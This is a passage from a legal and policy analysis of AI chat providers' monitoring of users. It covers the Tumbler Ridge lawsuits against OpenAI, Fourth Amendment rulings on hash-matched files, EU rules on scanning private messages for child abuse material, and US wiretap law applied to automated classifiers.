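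Solomon and other ministers had met OpenAI two days before the letter and left disappointed. Justice Minister Sean Fraser threatened legislation if the company did not change quickly, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. On the day of the meeting, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) urged the government to regulate chatbots through a planned online harms law. By April, Canada's AI Safety Institute was assessing OpenAI's safety protocols.

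OpenAI has cooperated less with British Columbia's privacy commissioner. The commissioner's office asked in February for information about OpenAI's policies and Van Rootselaar's exchanges with ChatGPT, opened an investigation in June, and in September ordered the company to produce documents. OpenAI has challenged the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The investigation concerns how ChatGPT used personal information in its answers and whether those answers could influence behaviour, so it could reveal more about the chats than the dispute over the police referral has so far.

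### The lawsuits

Seven victims and relatives sued OpenAI in a federal court in California in April. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026) reports that their lawyers chose California partly because Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000. Another 30 suits followed in September. Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports that the province also sued, accusing OpenAI of negligence and of designing an unsafe product, and wants the company to pay for a new school. The province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the September suits, saying it had walked away from mediation.

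On 18 November, OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits then pending. They argue that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games, and that they had no duty to warn the police.

One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, lost his wife in the attack. He relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten, and argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

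That is true, though a court could still extend the duty. The comparison with a therapist is weak in one respect, because OpenAI's reviewers read a stranger's transcript and, as far as anyone has reported, never questioned her. But they read it partly to decide whether she was dangerous, and the company could have called the police. The plaintiffs' best argument seems to be what OpenAI's staff concluded from the chats, rather than how much ChatGPT sounded like a therapist.

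The review has also become part of the argument over where to hold the trial. OpenAI had said British Columbia was the better place. As McIntyre reports, the plaintiffs answered that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was based in California.

### What a reviewer can and cannot tell

Threats are harder to judge than the solvent report. A reviewer can usually tell a crime novel from an angry message, but can't usually tell which angry people will attack.

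Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers examine 10,000 accounts a year that software has flagged for violence, and that 10 belong to people who will carry out an attack. If the reviewers refer 80% of the future attackers and 2% of everyone else, the police receive 8 correct warnings and about 200 false ones. With looser criteria, the reviewers might refer a ninth attacker, but the false referrals might rise to 5% of everyone else, or about 500 people. The police would then visit about 300 more harmless people to find one more attacker. OpenAI cited the distress of such visits as a reason not to report too readily.

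Many people would accept that trade to prevent a school shooting. But police have to investigate every referral, and a force that receives 60 false warnings for each correct one may start to treat them all as routine. Users who fear a police visit may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including users it might have persuaded to get help.

The lawsuits make human review a legal risk for the company. Until someone reads a flagged chat, the company has only a score that is probably wrong. Once an employee has judged the chat, perhaps in writing, the company has to defend whatever it did next. If courts decide that this judgement creates a duty to warn, companies will have an incentive to report more people, but also to keep employees from reading the text. Some designs, such as the replacement for Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, exclude the provider's reviewers to protect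 privacy.

Leaving flagged text unread might not protect a company for long, since a plaintiff could point to the flag and ask why nobody followed it up. Courts and lawmakers therefore have to decide when a duty to act should begin. If it begins only once a person has read the text, a company can avoid it by having nobody read it, but if it begins with the flag, companies will send the police many false alarms. A duty to have someone review the most serious flags would avoid both problems, but it would conflict with contracts that forbid human review.

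### When courts want the logs

Keeping chats also exposes them to people outside the company. OpenAI still had information about Van Rootselaar's accounts, so it could give that information to the police, and her messages are now the subject of a court dispute. Police can also use a warrant to demand stored chats.

The preservation order in The New York Times's copyright suit created a similar risk for the chats of users whom nobody suspected of anything. Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, issued it in May 2025. The newspaper wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and API customers without zero data retention, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu.

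OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but the logs it had already set aside remained available for the case. In November, Wang ordered the company to give the plaintiffs' lawyers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. District judge Sidney Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

Removing names may not protect someone like the manufacturer's employee with headaches, because a combination of ordinary details can identify a person, as in the attack on Clio.

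## Hash matches and the Fourth Amendment

American police also receive private files they never asked for. Google's software compares the files people upload with a list of hashes of known child sexual abuse images. According to Judge Pan (2026) in *United States v. Johnson*, Google sent 547,875 reports of such material in 2020 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to the police. Sometimes a Google employee looks at the file first, and sometimes the software reports it automatically. Courts disagree about whether police may open an automatically reported file without a warrant.

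The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Police conduct a search when they intrude on privacy that a person can reasonably expect. They generally need a warrant, which a judge grants if there is probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. If they search without one, a court may exclude what they found and any evidence it led to.

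### The parcel and the sniffer dog

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so a search by a private company does not violate it. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees opened a damaged parcel and found bags of white powder inside a tube. They put everything back and called the Drug Enforcement Administration, whose agent took the bags out again without a warrant. The Supreme Court allowed this because the agent was virtually certain to find nothing significant beyond what the employees had already seen. Under this private-search doctrine, police may repeat a private search without a warrant but may not go beyond it.

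*Walter v. United States* (1980) shows the limit. Boxes of films reached the wrong company, whose employees read the explicit descriptions on the boxes and held a film up to the light, but could not make out the pictures. The FBI then watched the films with a projector. The Court held that the FBI needed a warrant, though no majority of the justices agreed on the reason.

The agent in *Jacobsen* also tested the powder for cocaine, which FedEx had not done. The Court held that this was not a search, because the test could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine, and nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in contraband (things that are illegal to possess). If the powder was not cocaine, the test could not show whether it was sugar or talcum powder. The Court had applied the same reasoning to a dog sniffing luggage for drugs in *United States v. Place* (1983), and applied it again to a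 dog sniffing a car in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005).

A hash match resembles the parcel case because a Google employee once looked at a matching image, and it resembles the dog sniff because the software gives a yes-or-no result about contraband. It differs from the parcel case because the employee looked at someone else's copy, and from the dog sniff because an officer who opens the file sees the whole picture.

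### Luke Wilson's four attachments

In *United States v. Wilson*, Judge Berzon (2021) describes how one such report led to a conviction. On 4 June 2015, Google's software matched four images that Luke Wilson had attached to emails he may never have sent. Google employees had earlier looked at images with the same hashes and labelled them "A1", an industry code for a sex act involving a prepubescent child. As far as the evidence showed, Google had kept the hashes but not the images.

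Google's system reported Wilson's files to NCMEC, which added the approximate location of his internet connection and forwarded the report to a police task force in San Diego. Nobody at Google or NCMEC had opened the files. An agent at the task force opened all four without a warrant, following its usual procedure.

The agent then applied for a warrant to search Wilson's email account. He described the four images in detail but did not mention the A1 label or explain how Google had identified them. He found messages in which Wilson exchanged abuse images and offered to pay for new ones. Police then went to Wilson's home with a second warrant. As they knocked, an officer saw a backpack being thrown from the balcony. It held Wilson's chequebook and a thumb drive with thousands of abuse images, including the original four. A judge sentenced him to 11 years in prison.

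The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated the conviction. The government had argued that the agent merely confirmed what Google already knew. Berzon replied that the label gave only the child's general age and the general kind of act. By opening the files, the agent learned how many people they showed, what those people were doing and whether the images were illegal. She compared the label to the descriptions on the film boxes in *Walter*. The government also had not proved that Wilson's images exactly matched images on Google's list.

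The agent might have obtained a warrant without viewing the files if he had explained Google's screening to the judge. The task force now gets a warrant before it opens files that nobody at the provider has viewed. The stricter rule therefore takes police some extra time and paperwork, but they can still use hash matches.

A California appeals court had upheld the very same search in 2020, and the federal appeals courts have split as well.

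### An even split

| Defendant | Federal appeals court | Warrant needed to open a matched file? | Result for the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddick, 2018 | Fifth Circuit | No | Allowed |
| Miller, 2020 | Sixth Circuit | No | Allowed |
| Wilson, 2021 | Ninth Circuit | Yes | Excluded |
| Maher, 2024 | Second Circuit | Yes | Allowed, because police acted in good faith |
| Lowers, March 2026 | Fourth Circuit | Yes | Allowed, because its link to the illegal search was too remote |
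| Brillhart, July 2026 | Eleventh Circuit | No | Allowed |
| Johnson, July 2026 | D.C. Circuit | Undecided | Allowed, because police later relied on a judge's advice |

An earlier case, *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), is consistent with both positions. AOL's software had matched one email attachment, but NCMEC opened the email and looked at three other attachments too. The Tenth Circuit treated this as a government search that went beyond AOL's.

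Judge Newsom (2026) gives the best defence of opening matched files, in *United States v. Brillhart*. He argues that a hash differs from a label written by a person because a computer calculates it from all the data in the file. If two hashes match, the files are the same, so a Google employee has already seen the picture the officer will see. A computer is also less likely than a person to confuse two similar images. In Newsom's view, police exceed a private search by opening files the company had not examined, but not by examining the same file more closely.

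Newsom goes too far when he says that the hash "*is* the content", because nobody can reconstruct a picture from 32 characters. But his argument depends only on the weaker claim that the two files are identical.

Judge Raggi (2024), in *United States v. Maher*, answers that police did not repeat either of Google's searches. They did not run the hash comparison again, and they could not look at the image Google's employee had seen, because Google had apparently not kept it. This is a good point, because FedEx employees could tell an agent what was in the parcel, whereas Google could only tell police that a file had a certain hash and label. If Google had kept its copy, police could perhaps have looked at that and left the suspect's file closed until they had a warrant.

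The two sides also disagree about whose privacy the first look affected. Berzon, Raggi and, in *United States v. Lowers* (2026), Judge Thacker all stress that Fourth Amendment rights are personal. Nico Lowers could not have objected if police had searched a stranger's files, so Thacker reasons that Google's look at a stranger's file cannot reduce Lowers's privacy in his own files. Newsom replies that the match is the personal link, because it shows the same image is now in the suspect's account.

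The accuracy of hash matching also mattered in *Lowers*. Google's software had matched 156 files, and an employee had opened 31 of them. A detective then opened at least three of the others. At the appeal hearing, the government said the error rate was below one in 9.2 quintillion, but conceded that no expert in the case had given that figure, which came from other courts' rulings.

Even if the figure is right, it covers only the chance that two different files share an exact hash, not the chance that an employee mislabelled an image. If one in 1,000 listed images were lawful, and all the listed images were equally common, perfect matching would still lead police to a lawful image once in every 1,000 matches. Thacker cites a 2024 case in which Facebook reported a match and an FBI agent opened two images that did not meet the legal definition.

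The figure is even less informative about software that looks for similar files. In *Johnson*, Google's video matching could flag a slightly altered copy, or a long video with a short illegal passage. Pan knew of no court that had accepted an inexact match as a private search, and she declined to do so. She assumed that the detective had needed a warrant when he first opened three or four of the files. But he had later applied for one, and a magistrate judge had told him he didn't need it, so the evidence remained admissible. Apple's abandoned photo scan also allowed for small changes, but it would have avoided this problem because Apple employees would have looked at the pictures before reporting them.

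Pan's colleague Raymond Randolph would have gone further and found that Johnson could not reasonably expect his files to be private, because Google had told him it might check them and report abuse images. Raggi and Thacker had rejected that argument. Hotel guests know that housekeeping can enter their rooms, but they don't expect the police to do so. Google's terms in *Maher* also told users not to assume that it reviewed their content.

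Randolph also compared Google's software to a sniffer dog. The comparison supports the scan better than it supports opening the file. A dog's alert can give police grounds for a warrant to open a suitcase, but does not let them open it on the spot. Police can search a car without a warrant after an alert, partly because the driver could leave, but the files in *Lowers* had been waiting for more than seven months.

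The Supreme Court had not settled the question when the D.C. Circuit decided *Johnson* on 31 July 2026. The rulings in favour of privacy have rarely helped defendants, as the table shows. That may change, because police in the Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits will find it hard to claim that they thought they didn't need a warrant.

### Why a classifier's flag is different

These cases clearly cover a chatbot provider that matches uploaded images against a list of known hashes, but classifiers are different. Suppose the chemical manufacturer's American branch sends its solvent report to a chatbot, a classifier flags it as related to chemical weapons, and the provider forwards it to the FBI without reading it.

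The private-search doctrine would be a poor basis for opening the report. At the error rates in the invented example at the start, about one flag in 106 would be correct, which is far from virtual certainty. Such a flag alone would probably not even justify a warrant. Even if the flag were more precise, the police would be the first people to read the report or an identical one. Newsom expressly left open whether a private search can count if no human was involved, so the classifier's flag might not count even in the Eleventh Circuit.

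The contraband argument faces obstacles besides accuracy. Even a perfect classifier for weapons instructions would reveal lawful facts about people's work and interests, because writing about toxic gases, unlike possessing cocaine, is usually legal. The classifier also gives a graded score. A middling score for chemical weapons suggests that the manufacturer's document concerns dangerous chemicals, whereas a negative cocaine test revealed nothing else about the powder.

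The argument that a scan isn't a search is stronger for a classifier that detects new images of child abuse, because those images are contraband. But the classifier has to distinguish illegal pictures from legal ones, which trained people sometimes get wrong, and its mistakes would expose lawful family photos. If the government proved the classifier reliable, its flag might support a warrant, which is all a sniffer dog's alert does for a suitcase.

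A provider's use of human reviewers therefore affects its customers' protection from the police as well as from the provider. If an OpenAI employee reads a flagged chat and sends it to American police, the private-search doctrine lets the police read what the employee read without a warrant, but not the rest of the account. If the provider's system prevents employees from reading the chat, police in the Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits would need a warrant to read it. Separate wiretap and privacy statutes limit what the company itself may intercept or disclose.

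### A duty to report without a duty to search

Section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC once they have actual knowledge of it. A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine. But the section does not require providers to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for such material.

Thacker reads "apparent" broadly, to include images that may be lawful. The law firm ZwillGen welcomes this reading in *Fourth Circuit Clarifies Two Important Points for Providers* (2026), because providers often can't tell a young adult from a teenager and the law shields them from liability for honest mistakes. The rule is sensible for reporting, but it weakens the argument that police can open every reported file without a warrant, since some of those files will be lawful.

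When de Mello Barreto compared possible rules in *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (2025), AI companies had no similarly clear duty to report suspected bioweapons work or cyberattacks. A California bill would have required developers to report AI safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but the governor vetoed it. A duty only to report gives companies a reason not to look, as does a duty to warn that begins only when someone reads a chat. De Mello Barreto warns that companies might also adopt encryption that makes looking impossible.

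If lawmakers required AI companies to monitor their users, the private-search doctrine might not cover that monitoring, because it applies only to private searches. Courts treat a company as the government's agent if the government sufficiently encourages or participates in its search. The reporting law has survived this test because companies can choose not to search. In *United States v. Rosenow*, the Ninth Circuit said that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching."

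If Congress ordered AI companies to scan every chat for weapons plans, the companies would no longer be scanning by choice, and the scan could count as a government search of millions of people without a warrant or any suspicion against them. Defendants could ask courts to exclude the flagged chats, so the law might make it harder to convict the dangerous users it was meant to catch. Courts might uphold a compulsory scan for exact copies of verified abuse images because it detects only contraband. A compulsory weapons classifier would be much harder to defend because it also reveals lawful speech.

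De Mello Barreto suggests borrowing from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which makes banks keep certain records and report large transactions. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1974, partly because it covered specific kinds of transactions and the government needed legal process to get the records. A similar AI law could limit scans to a few defined dangers, forbid companies from sending unflagged chats in bulk, set dates for deletion and stop police from using the data in cases involving lesser crimes.

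But people tell chatbots things that bank records don't reveal. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court protected phone location records even though a phone company held them. Its reasons included how revealing the records were, how much they covered and how hard it was to avoid creating them. De Mello Barreto thinks the first two reasons apply strongly to AI chats and could make blanket monitoring unconstitutional. The third is weaker because users choose what to type, though he expects it to become stronger as AI is built into ordinary work software. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), the Court again treated location data differently from bank records. Randolph argued in *Johnson* that this ruling did not help someone who had deliberately uploaded illegal files. His argument is harder to apply to an employee whose company puts a chatbot in her word processor.

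## Scanning private messages under European law

The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, but European privacy law also restrains companies, even when only their software processes a message. Under EU rules, an email or messaging provider may not scan private messages without its users' consent. A 2021 exception lets providers scan for child sexual abuse without consent. It lapsed on 3 April 2026, and the EU revived it in July, but it no longer covers end-to-end encrypted messages.

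### Why scanning needed an exception

The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the confidentiality of communications. At first it did not cover webmail or messaging apps, which had to follow only the EU's general data-protection law, the GDPR. On 21 December 2020, a wider definition of communications services brought them under the directive. Scanning that had previously been lawful now required users' consent or a national law that allowed it.

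Regulation 2021/1232 lifted the ban only for finding and reporting child sexual abuse. Companies could choose whether to scan. The EU meant the exception to last three years, then extended it to April 2026 while it negotiated a permanent law.

The revived version appears in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026). It covers hash matching to find known images and classifiers to detect new images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sex. Companies can report a match with a known image automatically, but a person must confirm a new image or suspected grooming before the company reports it. Companies may keep the data for up to 12 months and must publish their error rates every year.

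Software that scans text must also be unable to "deduce the substance of the content" and able only to detect patterns that point to possible abuse. This is close to a legal definition of content-blind software, but it is hard to apply. A list of suspicious phrases would pass but miss a lot of grooming. A general language model that can spot grooming can also summarise the conversation, so it arguably fails even if it returns only a score. A small classifier trained only on grooming is a borderline case, because it has to extract some meaning to compute its score, much as a probe does. A strict reading would therefore discourage companies from using the general models that did best in CeSIA's tests.

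Under the regulation, scanning affects privacy even when only software does it. The preamble describes voluntary scanning as an interference with the rights of all users, including those whom the software does not flag.

### How the exception lapsed and came back

In a first vote in March 2026, the European Parliament agreed to extend the exception to August 2027 under strict conditions. According to Help Net Security's *EU Parliament backs extension of CSAM detection rules until 2027* (2026), companies could scan only for known material or material that users or recognised organisations had flagged. They would have to target people whom a judicial authority reasonably suspected, and could not scan end-to-end encrypted messages.

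The Council, which represents the member states, wanted a plain two-year extension. Talks broke down on 16 March, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). The centre-right group then asked Parliament to accept the Council's version unchanged. Markéta Gregorová, a Czech Pirate Party member, says in Lupa.cz's *Konec plošného skenování konverzací* that her amendment passed and the group then voted against its own proposal. Parliament rejected the extension.

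On the day the exception lapsed, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap promised in a joint statement to "continue to take voluntary action" (Microsoft, *Reaffirming our commitment to child safety*, 2026). A spokesperson for the European Commission, the EU's executive, said companies could no longer proactively search private communications without a legal basis, according to heise online's *Chat control*. But Lupa.cz reports that the Commission would not say whether the four companies were breaking the law. Gregorová complained to two Czech regulators.

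*Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) reports that the companies relied on their own terms of service and on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on illegal content online. Neither seems a strong basis. A duty to remove illegal content does not give companies permission to search private messages for it. Few people read terms of service, so accepting them is doubtful consent, and the terms do not bind a correspondent who uses another service.

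In July the Council's version returned to Parliament for a second reading, where rejecting it required a majority of all members, then 360, rather than a majority of those voting. The text survived on 9 July although 314 members voted to reject it and 276 voted against rejection, with 17 abstaining, according to IBTimes UK's *EU Backs Chat Control Extension*.

Parliament did vote to narrow the exception. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) records that members excluded from it every message where end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" seem to rule out using the exception to scan a message on the phone before it is encrypted.

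The Council accepted the amended text on 23 July, with Hungary against and Belgium abstaining. France voted in favour but complained that the encryption exclusion was "very broad", according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026). The exception now runs until 3 April 2028. By December, Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo were scanning voluntarily, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* on the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org.

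### What the gap shows about scanning

Reports of child abuse dropped only slightly after the lapse, though Germany's federal police, the BKA, had warned that it would cause a drastic fall. In June the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day from NCMEC in the United States. It said the number often fluctuated and found no concrete link between the drop and the end of the exception.

Meister concludes that the EU does not need a law on voluntary scanning. That goes too far, because several large companies had carried on scanning without the law. The figures suggest that they were willing to do so, but do not show what would happen if they stopped.

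During an earlier gap in 2021, before the first exception took effect, Facebook switched off its scanning of private messages in the EU. NCMEC's reports from EU accounts fell by 58% over 18 weeks in that period, according to Antena 3's *UE a lăsat să expire legea care permitea scanarea*. This suggests that scanning produces a large share of the reports, though detected crimes may not have fallen by as much, since many reports concern the same images or turn out to be wrong.

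### How accurate the scanning is

The official evidence on accuracy is poor. In its first review of the exception, in December 2023, the Commission found the available data insufficient to decide whether the scanning was proportionate. Companies had counted and reported their results in different ways. The revived regulation therefore requires companies to report in a standard form, but Parliament and the Council renewed the exception before receiving the first of these reports, which are due in early 2027.

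According to Meister, only slightly more than half of the NCMEC reports that reach the BKA are relevant under criminal law. In Ireland, police received more than 4,000 NCMEC reports in 2020 and found that 471, or just under 12%, did not concern abuse material. Revilloud (2026) writes in *EU-Chatkontrolle* that, according to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, the police kept the data from those cases anyway.

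The two countries' figures aren't directly comparable. The Irish police counted reports that did not involve abuse material, while the German figure may include reports of troubling pictures that are not criminal. Neither figure is a false-positive rate. If a company scans a billion messages and sends the police 10,000 reports, 5,000 of them wrong, it has wrongly reported only one message in 200,000, but half the reports the police have to check are wrong. Both figures are accurate, so defenders of scanning can cite the first and critics the second.

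F-News' *EU-Chatkontrolle* summarises an open letter of 1 December 2026 in which 594 scientists argue that the technology is too unreliable for mass use. They say the usual hashes for known images, including Microsoft's PhotoDNA, are less accurate than claimed and easy to evade, and that an attacker could use them to incriminate hundreds of thousands of innocent people. They know of no system that detects new images or grooming with an error rate below a few per cent.

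The warning about known images fits what Struppek and colleagues found with Apple's NeuralHash. It also exposes a weakness in the regulation, which requires human confirmation for new material but not for matches with known images. A harmless picture forged to match a known image could therefore reach the police without anyone at the company noticing that it is harmless.

For new images, the scientists fear that the authorities would receive private data from millions of innocent people. Human confirmation should stop most false alarms from leaving the company, but it requires employees to look at the pictures. If a service scanned 10 million private images a day with a false-positive rate of 1%, its staff would have to look at about 100,000 innocent pictures daily, some of them intimate. At two minutes per picture, this would take more than 400 full-time employees.

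### The dispute over a permanent law

The Commission proposed a permanent law in May 2022. It would have let authorities order a provider to scan for abuse images for up to 24 months and for grooming for up to 12 months, even on encrypted services, according to Mondaq's *Chat Control*. Both Parliament and the Council have since rejected compulsory scanning of encrypted messages.

Parliament and the Council disagree about unencrypted messages. Parliament, although more worried about surveillance, wants to keep compulsory scanning but limit it to suspects. The Council wants to drop the compulsory orders and make voluntary scanning of everyone permanent. A sixth round of political talks at the end of September failed to settle this, according to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* on netzpolitik.org. The Council feared that scanning only individual suspects would find less abuse material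 than voluntary scanning does.

That fear is reasonable, but targeting would also make the flags far more reliable. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of abuse and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. If one message in 100,000 contains abuse, about one flag in 1,100 is correct. If a judge limits the scan to suspects, and one in ten of their messages contains abuse, about 91% of flags are correct. However, a targeted scan would miss offenders whom nobody suspects yet, and finding them is the main purpose of scanning everyone.

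*EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that in late November the Council was apparently considering bypassing Parliament's negotiators. The next idea, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, was to adopt both voluntary scanning and wider compulsory orders. Konstantin Macher of the civil-rights group Digitale Gesellschaft called this ridiculous because adding targeted measures to mass surveillance is not a compromise between the two.

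Ireland, which holds the Council's presidency, also proposed dropping the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the voluntary rules. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow scanning on users' devices. Negotiators planned to finish on 8 December, but as of 2 December it was far from certain that they would.

### How European courts treat software that looks

If the dispute reaches the courts, judges will have to decide how much it matters that software does the first check. Three European courts have considered this question for government surveillance.

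*Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021) concerned British intelligence agencies that intercepted communications in bulk. The European Court of Human Rights distinguished four stages: collecting and briefly storing messages, searching them with software, having analysts examine the results, and keeping or sharing what they found. The court held that privacy rights apply at every stage, but that the interference grows from one stage to the next. If an agency collects messages and discards them at once, the court does not consider the interference particularly significant. The need for safeguards is greatest when an analyst examines what someone wrote. The United Kingdom still lost the case, partly because no independent body had authorised the interception.

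The Court of Justice of the EU is stricter. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it considered a French law that let the state make telecoms companies run software on their customers' traffic and location data to look for signs of terrorism. The court called this a particularly serious interference because it covered everyone, whatever happened to the data afterwards. A state may order it only when facing a serious threat to national security, for a limited time and under review by a court or independent body. Because such software makes mistakes, a person must also re-examine each positive result before the state acts against anyone.

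The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Strasbourg court compared stages in the treatment of one message. The EU court also considered how many people the software checked, and an intrusion that is slight for one person can be serious when a state imposes it on a whole population.

German police used cameras to read the licence plates of passing cars and compare them with a list of wanted vehicles. In 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court held that this did not interfere with a driver's rights if the plate did not match and the system deleted it immediately, without a trace. In 2018 the court reversed its position and held that the check interfered with the driver's rights even then, because the police captured every plate deliberately in order to check every car. The court reasoned that people should be able to drive around without the state checking whether it is looking for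 them.

The later view is more convincing, because a traveller whose bag is scanned and found clean has still been searched, even if the operator forgets the bag at once. But the 2018 decision concerns only whether there was an interference. Immediate deletion still counts in the government's favour when deciding whether the interference was justified.

### What this means for AI chats

The ePrivacy ban probably does not cover an ordinary conversation with a chatbot. The EU's definition of a messaging service requires an exchange between people, and the employee who pastes in the solvent report is writing to a model. If the ban does not apply, Microsoft needs no special exception to run its filters on the report, although the GDPR still applies to any personal data in it. Webmail was in roughly the same legal position before December 2020.

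The law is less clear when a chatbot joins a conversation between people. An employee might ask it to summarise a thread of private messages, or several colleagues might share a group chat with it. A safety classifier would then process one person's message to another. A provider could not simply rely on the child-abuse exception, which does not cover weapons or cyberattacks.

The court rulings do not apply directly to OpenAI or Microsoft when they screen text voluntarily. They would matter if the EU ordered AI companies to scan every chat for weapons plans. A government could not avoid *La Quadrature du Net* by promising that no person would see the text. It would presumably have to show a serious threat and accept limits on how long the scanning lasted. It might face a stricter test, since the French software analysed only traffic and location data, while a weapons classifier processes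 what people write.

The rulings also help to judge how much a voluntary promise of content-blind monitoring protects people. Under the reasoning of the 2018 ruling, the manufacturer's employee has been checked even if the classifier gives her report a low score and deletes it. But on the Strasbourg scale, that is a much smaller intrusion than a reviewer opening the report, so keeping staff from reading the text does protect her.

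It protects her less well when the classifier makes a mistake. Both the EU court and the child-abuse regulation call for a person to check uncertain results before they have serious consequences. Under modified abuse monitoring, Microsoft may restrict a customer's access after automated review alone. If EU lawmakers applied the same standard to AI services, a provider that promised nobody would ever open the text could not cut off a customer because of a score. A person, perhaps at the customer's own company, would have to read the text first.

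## Whether software "reads" under American wiretap law

American wiretap statutes forbid specific acts, whereas European courts weigh how deeply a check intrudes on privacy. An American case can therefore depend on what a verb means. Federal law forbids intercepting a message, which it defines as acquiring the message's contents. California forbids reading a message or trying to learn what it means. Judges have applied these laws to software that scans emails, phone calls and chats, and they disagree about when a scan is lawful.

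### Acquiring, reading and learning

The federal Wiretap Act defines interception as the "aural or other acquisition of the contents" of a communication through a device, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Definition—"Intercept"*. Contents include any "information concerning the substance, purport, or meaning" of the communication. Neither definition mentions a person who reads or listens.

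The account, time and length of a message do not count as contents, but a classifier's label arguably does, because it records something about the message's meaning. A provider that deletes the text and keeps the label may therefore still hold contents, even if it treats the label as metadata, as OpenAI does.

Section 631 of the California Penal Code applies to anyone who "reads, or attempts to read, or to learn the contents or meaning" of a message in transit without the consent of all parties. "Reads" suggests a person, but a company wants a classifier to do roughly what the statute calls learning a message's meaning. Under the federal wiretap act, the consent of one party is usually enough.

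California's legislature passed its wiretap law in 1967 with telephone taps in mind. Plaintiffs can now claim $5,000 per violation without proving harm, according to *The Chatbot on the Witness Stand* (Loring, Ramsden and Lee, 2026). A business that held 10,000 unlawful chats with customers could owe $50 million.

### Google's scanning of Gmail

In 2013, Gmail had more than 400 million users, and Google's software scanned their emails to choose which advertisements to show them. Some Gmail users sued under federal and state wiretap laws, as did people who had emailed Gmail users from other services. The plaintiffs also accused Google of using the scans to build profiles of users.

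In its motion to dismiss the case, Google (2013) stressed that the scanning was fully automated, with no human review, but its main legal arguments relied on two exceptions. The first is that the Wiretap Act does not count equipment that a provider uses "in the ordinary course of its business" as an intercepting device. Google argued that every email provider has to scan messages, and that the plaintiffs' theory would outlaw even the tools people use to search their own inboxes. The second exception is consent. Google argued that Gmail users had consented by accepting its terms, and that anyone who sends an email implicitly accepts that machines will process it.

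In *In re Google Inc. Gmail Litigation* (2013), Judge Lucy Koh of the federal court for the Northern District of California let most of the case go ahead. She held that a scan is "ordinary" only if it helps to deliver the email or is incidental to delivering it. According to the complaint, Gmail could deliver email without scanning it to target advertisements, and ran that scan separately from its spam and virus checks. Koh also held that a company that breaks its own privacy policies may be acting outside its ordinary business. She rejected Google's consent defence too, according to Inside Privacy's *Court Denies Google's Motion to Dismiss Gmail Wiretap Claims*.

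Google cited a Senate report, which said that providers may have to monitor traffic to route messages and that this was allowed because it did "not involve humans listening in on voice conversations." Google could take that as approval of automated scanning in general, but Koh took it as approval only of monitoring that a provider needs to run its service. Her reading fits the report's examples, although it gives little weight to the reason the report gave.

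Koh had to assume at that stage that the plaintiffs' factual claims were true, so her ruling did not establish that Google had broken the law. Ten weeks later, Magistrate Judge Paul Grewal of the same court dismissed a similar suit in *In re Google, Inc. Privacy Policy Litigation* (2013). JD Supra's *A House Divided* contrasts his broad reading of the business exception with Koh's narrow one. A later Gmail suit with overlapping allegations, *Matera v. Google Inc* (2016), partly survived Google's challenge to the plaintiff's right to sue.

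A weapons classifier is more like a spam filter than an advertising system, and Koh thought some spam control might count as ordinary business. But a chatbot can answer questions without a weapons classifier, just as Gmail could deliver email without advertisements, so a strict version of her test might not cover the classifier. A provider could also rely on another part of the act, which lets its staff intercept messages when this is necessary to protect its "rights or property". That could include stopping people from using its model for attacks. Consent is probably the simplest defence, provided the terms describe the monitoring plainly. Koh's point about broken policies also gives some legal force to a promise of content-blind monitoring, because a provider that promised no employee would read the solvent report could hardly call it ordinary business if one did.

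### Chatbots and their vendors

Under California law, a party to a conversation does not count as eavesdropping on it. Someone who uses ChatGPT directly is writing to OpenAI's model, so OpenAI can argue that it is a party. The recent lawsuits mostly concern businesses that put another company's AI on their website or phone line. The customer thinks she is talking to the business, but a vendor she may never have heard of processes the whole conversation.

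Courts use two tests to decide whether a software vendor that handles a business's conversations is an eavesdropper. Under the extension test, a vendor that uses the conversation only on the business's behalf is no different from a tape recorder the business owns. Under the capability test, the vendor is a third party if it could use the conversation for its own purposes, whether or not it does.

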